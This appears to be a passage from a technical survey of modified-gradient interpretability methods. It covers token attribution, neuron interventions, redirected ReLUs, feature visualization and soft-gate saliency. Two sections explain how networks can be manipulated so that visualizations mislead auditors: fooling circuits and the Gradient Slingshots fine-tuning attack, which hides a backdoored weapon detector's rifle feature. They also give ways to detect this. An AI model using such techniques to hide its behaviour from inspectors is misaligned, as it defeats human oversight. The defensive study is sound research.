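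Edin and colleagues tested GIM as a way of scoring input tokens. One of their measures was comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. On this measure, AttnLRP beat GIM on several combinations of model and dataset, including by 0.61 to 0.51 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a fact-checking dataset. Integrated gradients beat GIM by 0.47 to 0.42 for Gemma-2 2B on the same dataset, even though Edin and colleagues had used that combination and one other to choose GIM's temperature.

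They also removed GIM's modifications one at a time. Removing the half rule or the frozen normalization usually did much more damage than removing the higher temperature. But the best rule can depend on the model and the measure. On Qwen-2.5 3B, letting the gradient pass through the normalization raised comprehensiveness on five of six datasets, from 0.63 to 0.81 in the largest case. It also worsened sufficiency, which is how well the model does with only the highest-scoring tokens, on five of the six.

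*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt et al., 2026) uses modified gradients to choose which neurons to change so that a model performs a task without being shown examples. The table gives average accuracy with 64 neurons changed, for extractive tasks (the answer is in the prompt) and abstractive tasks (it is not).

| Model and type of task | True gradient | Modified gradient | Modified gradient with refinement |
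|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, abstractive | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3, abstractive | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3, abstractive | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2, extractive | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3, extractive | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, extractive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Without refinement, the modified gradient did worse than the true gradient in three of the six rows, although Ernst and colleagues conclude that it helps consistently. Its average advantage was about 3 percentage points. Refinement, which repeatedly updates which neurons to change and by how much while running the altered model, added another 25 points.

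On one translation task, Ernst and colleagues took the 16 neurons that the modified gradient ranked highest for raising the correct token's logit and changed them in the real model. Changing some of them lowered the logit instead. The effects of others rose and then fell as the change grew, or depended on the activity of a neuron in another layer. A single backward pass can't represent these last two patterns because it treats the logit as a linear function of those neurons, whichever values it freezes.

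## Sending gradients through inactive ReLUs

A modified gradient can also guide a search for an image that activates part of a network. If the chosen unit is inactive on the starting image, its true gradient is zero, so the search never changes the image. Some software therefore sends a nonzero gradient through the inactive ReLU in place of the true one until the unit activates.

### Searching for an image that excites a unit

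*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, uses the kind of search that Simonyan and colleagues ran for class scores. The search starts from random noise, and its target can also be a single neuron or a whole feature map.

Without further constraints, the search mostly produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. To discourage these patterns, researchers penalize fine detail, or they shift, rotate and scale the image slightly before each step so that fragile patterns don't survive. They can also search only among images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell which parts came from the generative network.

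If the chosen unit is inactive on the starting noise, its gradient is zero and the optimization stalls. An experimenter can avoid this by maximizing the ReLU's input instead of its output. That doesn't help if all the units in some lower layer are inactive, because every path back to the pixels then passes through a ReLU whose gradient is zero.

### The redirected ReLU

Lucid, a library for feature visualization, deals with the stall by using a redirected ReLU. A reimplementation for PyTorch, *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, gives the exact rule. As before, let z be a ReLU's input and s the backward signal from above, here the derivative of the quantity the search is maximizing. For each image, the code first applies the ordinary ReLU mask to the whole layer. If any non-zero signal gets through, it uses the ordinary gradient. If none does, it sends down

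s · 1[z ≥ 0 or s > 0]

An inactive unit then passes on only signals that would raise its input. The code tests for the opposite sign because it minimizes a loss. In a stalled layer, the active units have no signal to pass on, so the formula reduces to s · 1[s > 0], which is the deconvnet's rule.

A variant handles ReLU6, which caps its output at 6. When the layer has stalled, a unit above the cap can pass on a signal only if that signal would lower the unit's input.

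The redirection lasts for the first 16 batches, which here means 16 steps of the search, and the ordinary ReLU gradient applies after that. If the surrounding program doesn't pass in the step count, the redirection stays on. The code replaces only ReLUs at the top level of the model, so it would miss those inside the blocks of a ResNet.

Take a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 2.5), starting at x = 0 with a step size of 0.25:

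| Step | x | z | Output | True gradient | Redirected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

With the true gradient, x would never leave 0, but with the redirected gradient the unit switches on at step 3, and from then on the two rules give the same gradient. The 16 steps aren't always enough. With a step size of 0.02, x would reach only 0.64 by the time the redirection ended, and the search would stall again.

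In the cat-and-dog network, the rule would change nothing for the cat logit. Hidden units A and C already pass signals, so unit B stays blocked.

*Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024), by Linse, Barth and Martinetz, takes a related approach. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so some gradient always gets through. The paper uses a different slope in the backward pass, which makes activation maximization easier without changing the forward pass.

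### What the forward pass can check

At x = 0, the redirected gradient of 2 is false, since a small increase in x doesn't raise the output. This would be an error in a saliency map, but it does little harm in a search, because the experimenter can run the final image through the unmodified network and check the unit's activation. If following the false gradient didn't help, the activation will still be zero. The true gradient also guides the later steps, so the search can settle only where the real function is flat or has a peak. Guided backpropagation has no equally simple check, because running an image through the network doesn't show what its map should have been.

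Redirecting the gradient leaves the peaks where they are but can still change which peak, and so which image, the search reaches. Olah and colleagues make the same point about methods that blur or rescale the gradient. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 1) + w · ReLU(−x − 1), so that both large positive and large negative values of x excite it. At x = 0 both ReLUs are inactive, and the redirected gradient is 1 − w. With w = 0.5 the search moves right, with w = 2 it moves left, and with w = 1 it doesn't move. The final image therefore shows at most one of the two patterns that excite the unit.

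Real units have this problem too. For one unit, Olah and colleagues first obtained an image that suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then searched for several images at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. In such cases, the first image can pass the forward check and still lead someone to describe the unit wrongly.

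The noisy patterns from unconstrained searches also pass the check, since they excite their units strongly. The researcher rules them out by choosing constraints, so a recognizable picture partly reflects that choice.

### Units that behave differently on synthetic images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's visualization has nothing to do with its response to photographs. Their fooling circuit combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

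B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, the constant pushes B below zero, so A equals F. For a synthetic image, it pushes C below zero, so A equals D. Feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph along the way, so it follows the donut route throughout.

Adding such a circuit to every output unit of Inception-V1, an image classifier, made it possible to shuffle the visualizations among the classes or replace them with a picture of the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

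Their other method needs no classifier. It adds ReLUs that stay inactive on all the training images and switch on only when an activation is far above its natural range, as it usually is during feature visualization. In a ResNet-50, this made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy. A very strong response therefore doesn't guarantee relevance, because it may come from a part of the network that photographs never activate.

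### Gradient Slingshots

An auditor who inspected the architecture could find these extra units. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fine-tunes the existing weights instead of adding units. It assumes the attacker knows roughly where the search will start.

The attacker chooses a target image t and reshapes the unit's activation along a tunnel of synthetic images between the starting noise and t. Inside the tunnel, the activation at image q should be

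C − (γ/2) · ‖t − q‖²

where C and γ are constants. The gradient is γ(t − q), which points straight at the target. A step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ, so if εγ = 0.1, about 0.5% of the distance is left after 50 steps. Another part of the training objective keeps the activations on real images close to their original values, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much weight it gets.

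Bareeva and colleagues applied this to the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50, with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. Similarity in the table is the cosine between the two pictures' representations in CLIP, a separate vision model.

| α | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Similarity of the visualization to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07 | 0.53 |
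| 0.64 | 75.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 21.97 | 0.60 |

At α = 0.64, the network lost one percentage point of accuracy, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The visualization now showed the Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's composition. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack reproduced the target almost exactly.

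They also trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP with every assault rifle labelled as a non-weapon. An auditor might discover this by visualizing the internal feature for assault rifles. After the attack, that visualization looked like a penguin, while the detector still classified every assault rifle as a non-weapon and caught 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before.

The search follows the true gradient of the network it is given, and the final image is a peak of the unit's activation. The result is still misleading because the auditor wants to know how the unit responds to photographs, and the attack mostly leaves that response unchanged.

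That also makes the attack detectable. Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking which real images activate a feature most. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 images were the same before and after the attack, and none was a penguin. For the spider output, about 72 were the same, but a Dalmatian had moved into first place, so the attack had changed the response to at least one real image. Starting the search from a photograph might also help, since the attack changes only the region that a search from noise is likely to cross.

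### Visualizations of ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1, since most networks aren't built to deceive anyone. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualization with those produced by photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, so the activations for a visualization of a cat resembled those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of an airplane did. The score rose only in the last third.

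Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including those that respond to lighting and background, which a visualization need not reproduce. A visualization could excite the few units that matter most for "cat" and still get a low score. However, they found low scores even in middle layers thought to detect parts of objects, so anyone who reads a visualization as a typical input should have a separate reason for doing so.

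They also proved limits on what a perfect search could reveal. Two units can have the same highest and lowest activations, produced by the same images, and still respond differently to other images. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, both 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Even for functions this simple, knowing the two extremes isn't enough to predict whether a new input's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

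The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every function in a class, so visualizations can still be useful for the networks that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm them, and always together with real images.

### Soft gates as an explanation

Excitation pullbacks, which Satkiewicz and colleagues now call semantic pullbacks, also send signals of either sign through every inactive ReLU, whether or not the true gradient is zero. Because the result also serves as a saliency map, checking the final image can't show that the map is faithful.

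The method replaces the ReLU mask in the backward pass with Φ(z/τ), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z/τ. The temperature τ is 0.6 by default. In the cat-and-dog network, the units have z values of 3, −1 and 1, so the mask changes from (1, 0, 1) to approximately (1, 0.05, 0.95), and the cat map changes from (1, 3) to (0.86, 3.14). For max pooling, the method similarly divides the signal among all the positions in a region instead of sending it only to the largest.

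Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate the soft mask as an average. If a unit's input varies around z with a standard deviation of τ on nearby images, the unit is active on a fraction Φ(z/τ) of them. The soft map would then approximate the average true gradient over those images with a single backward pass. In a deep network, this requires the units to vary independently. If two units on a path are active on the same half of the nearby images, the path is open on half of them, but multiplying the two soft masks gives a quarter. Using one temperature for every ReLU also assumes that all their inputs vary by the same amount.

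Their more ambitious hypothesis about why the maps should be faithful is that the network does an important part of its computation along paths through strongly active units. Softening gives these paths relatively more weight, because a barely active unit with z = 0.1 has a hard mask of 1 but a soft mask of only 0.57. They also conjecture that training fixes most of the paths early on, but leave investigating this to future work.

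### Evidence for the soft gate

The evidence includes the pictures with ostrich features from the first section, and tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. These results are for ResNet-50:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

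Satkiewicz and colleagues compared four explanation procedures with and without the soft gate on ResNet-50 and VGG-11, using five measures. The soft gate helped in 33 of the 40 comparisons. The measures included infidelity, faithfulness correlation and maximum sensitivity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the map is used to predict how the score will change after square patches of the image are altered. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between predicted and actual changes across patches, and maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

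The first two measures come from running the real network on altered images, so they are better evidence than the pictures. But a correlation of 0.39 is still weak. Using patches also favours smooth maps, and blurring alone improved nearly all the maps in Song and colleagues' removal tests. A blurred version of the true gradient would be a useful control.

The comparison with SmoothGrad is a problem for the averaging argument. If SmoothGrad and the soft pullback both approximate a local average of true gradients, their maps should be similar, but their infidelity differs by a factor of 11. SmoothGrad may have used too few noisy copies, or random pixel noise may be a poor substitute for nearby natural images. It's also possible that the soft pullback works for some reason other than averaging.

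On class sensitivity, the soft pullback's maps for the correct class and a random class had an average correlation of only 0.06 on ResNet-50. But the standard deviation of the correlations was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the gradient, so strong positive and negative correlations on individual images could be cancelling out in the average.

### Testing the hypothesis

The averaging argument is the easiest part to test. A researcher could compute true gradients on many nearby images, average them, and measure the angle between the average and the soft pullback at each layer. If the angle grows with depth, the units are probably not varying independently.

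We could test whether the map describes the network's computation by using the soft masks as fixed multipliers in the forward pass, which gives the stand-in model from the previous section. In the cat-and-dog example, the stand-in has a cat logit of 4.86, compared with 5 in the real network. The gap could be much larger in a network with dozens of layers. If the stand-in ranked the classes differently from the real network, its gradient would be a poor explanation of the real network's choice.

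The temperature needs a test of its own, because it changes the predictions. These are the predicted and actual changes in the cat logit when one input of the small network goes to zero:

| | Setting x₁ to 0 | Setting x₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −2 | −3 |
| Soft mask, τ = 0.6 | −1.7 | −3.1 |
| Soft mask, τ = 3 | +0.9 | −3.8 |
| Actual change | +1 | −3 |

The wide gate gives a nearly correct prediction for x₁ because it includes the effect of unit B switching on, but it makes the prediction for x₂ worse. A fair test would use one set of images to choose the temperature and another to measure the predictions, with changes of several sizes.

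Researchers could test the claim about strong paths by keeping only the units with soft masks close to 1, replacing the other activations with their averages, and checking whether the class scores stay about the same. Units with large activations tend to matter anyway, so this selection would need to preserve the scores better than one based on activation size alone. To check whether the paths settle early in training, researchers could compare the masks for the same images at several checkpoints.
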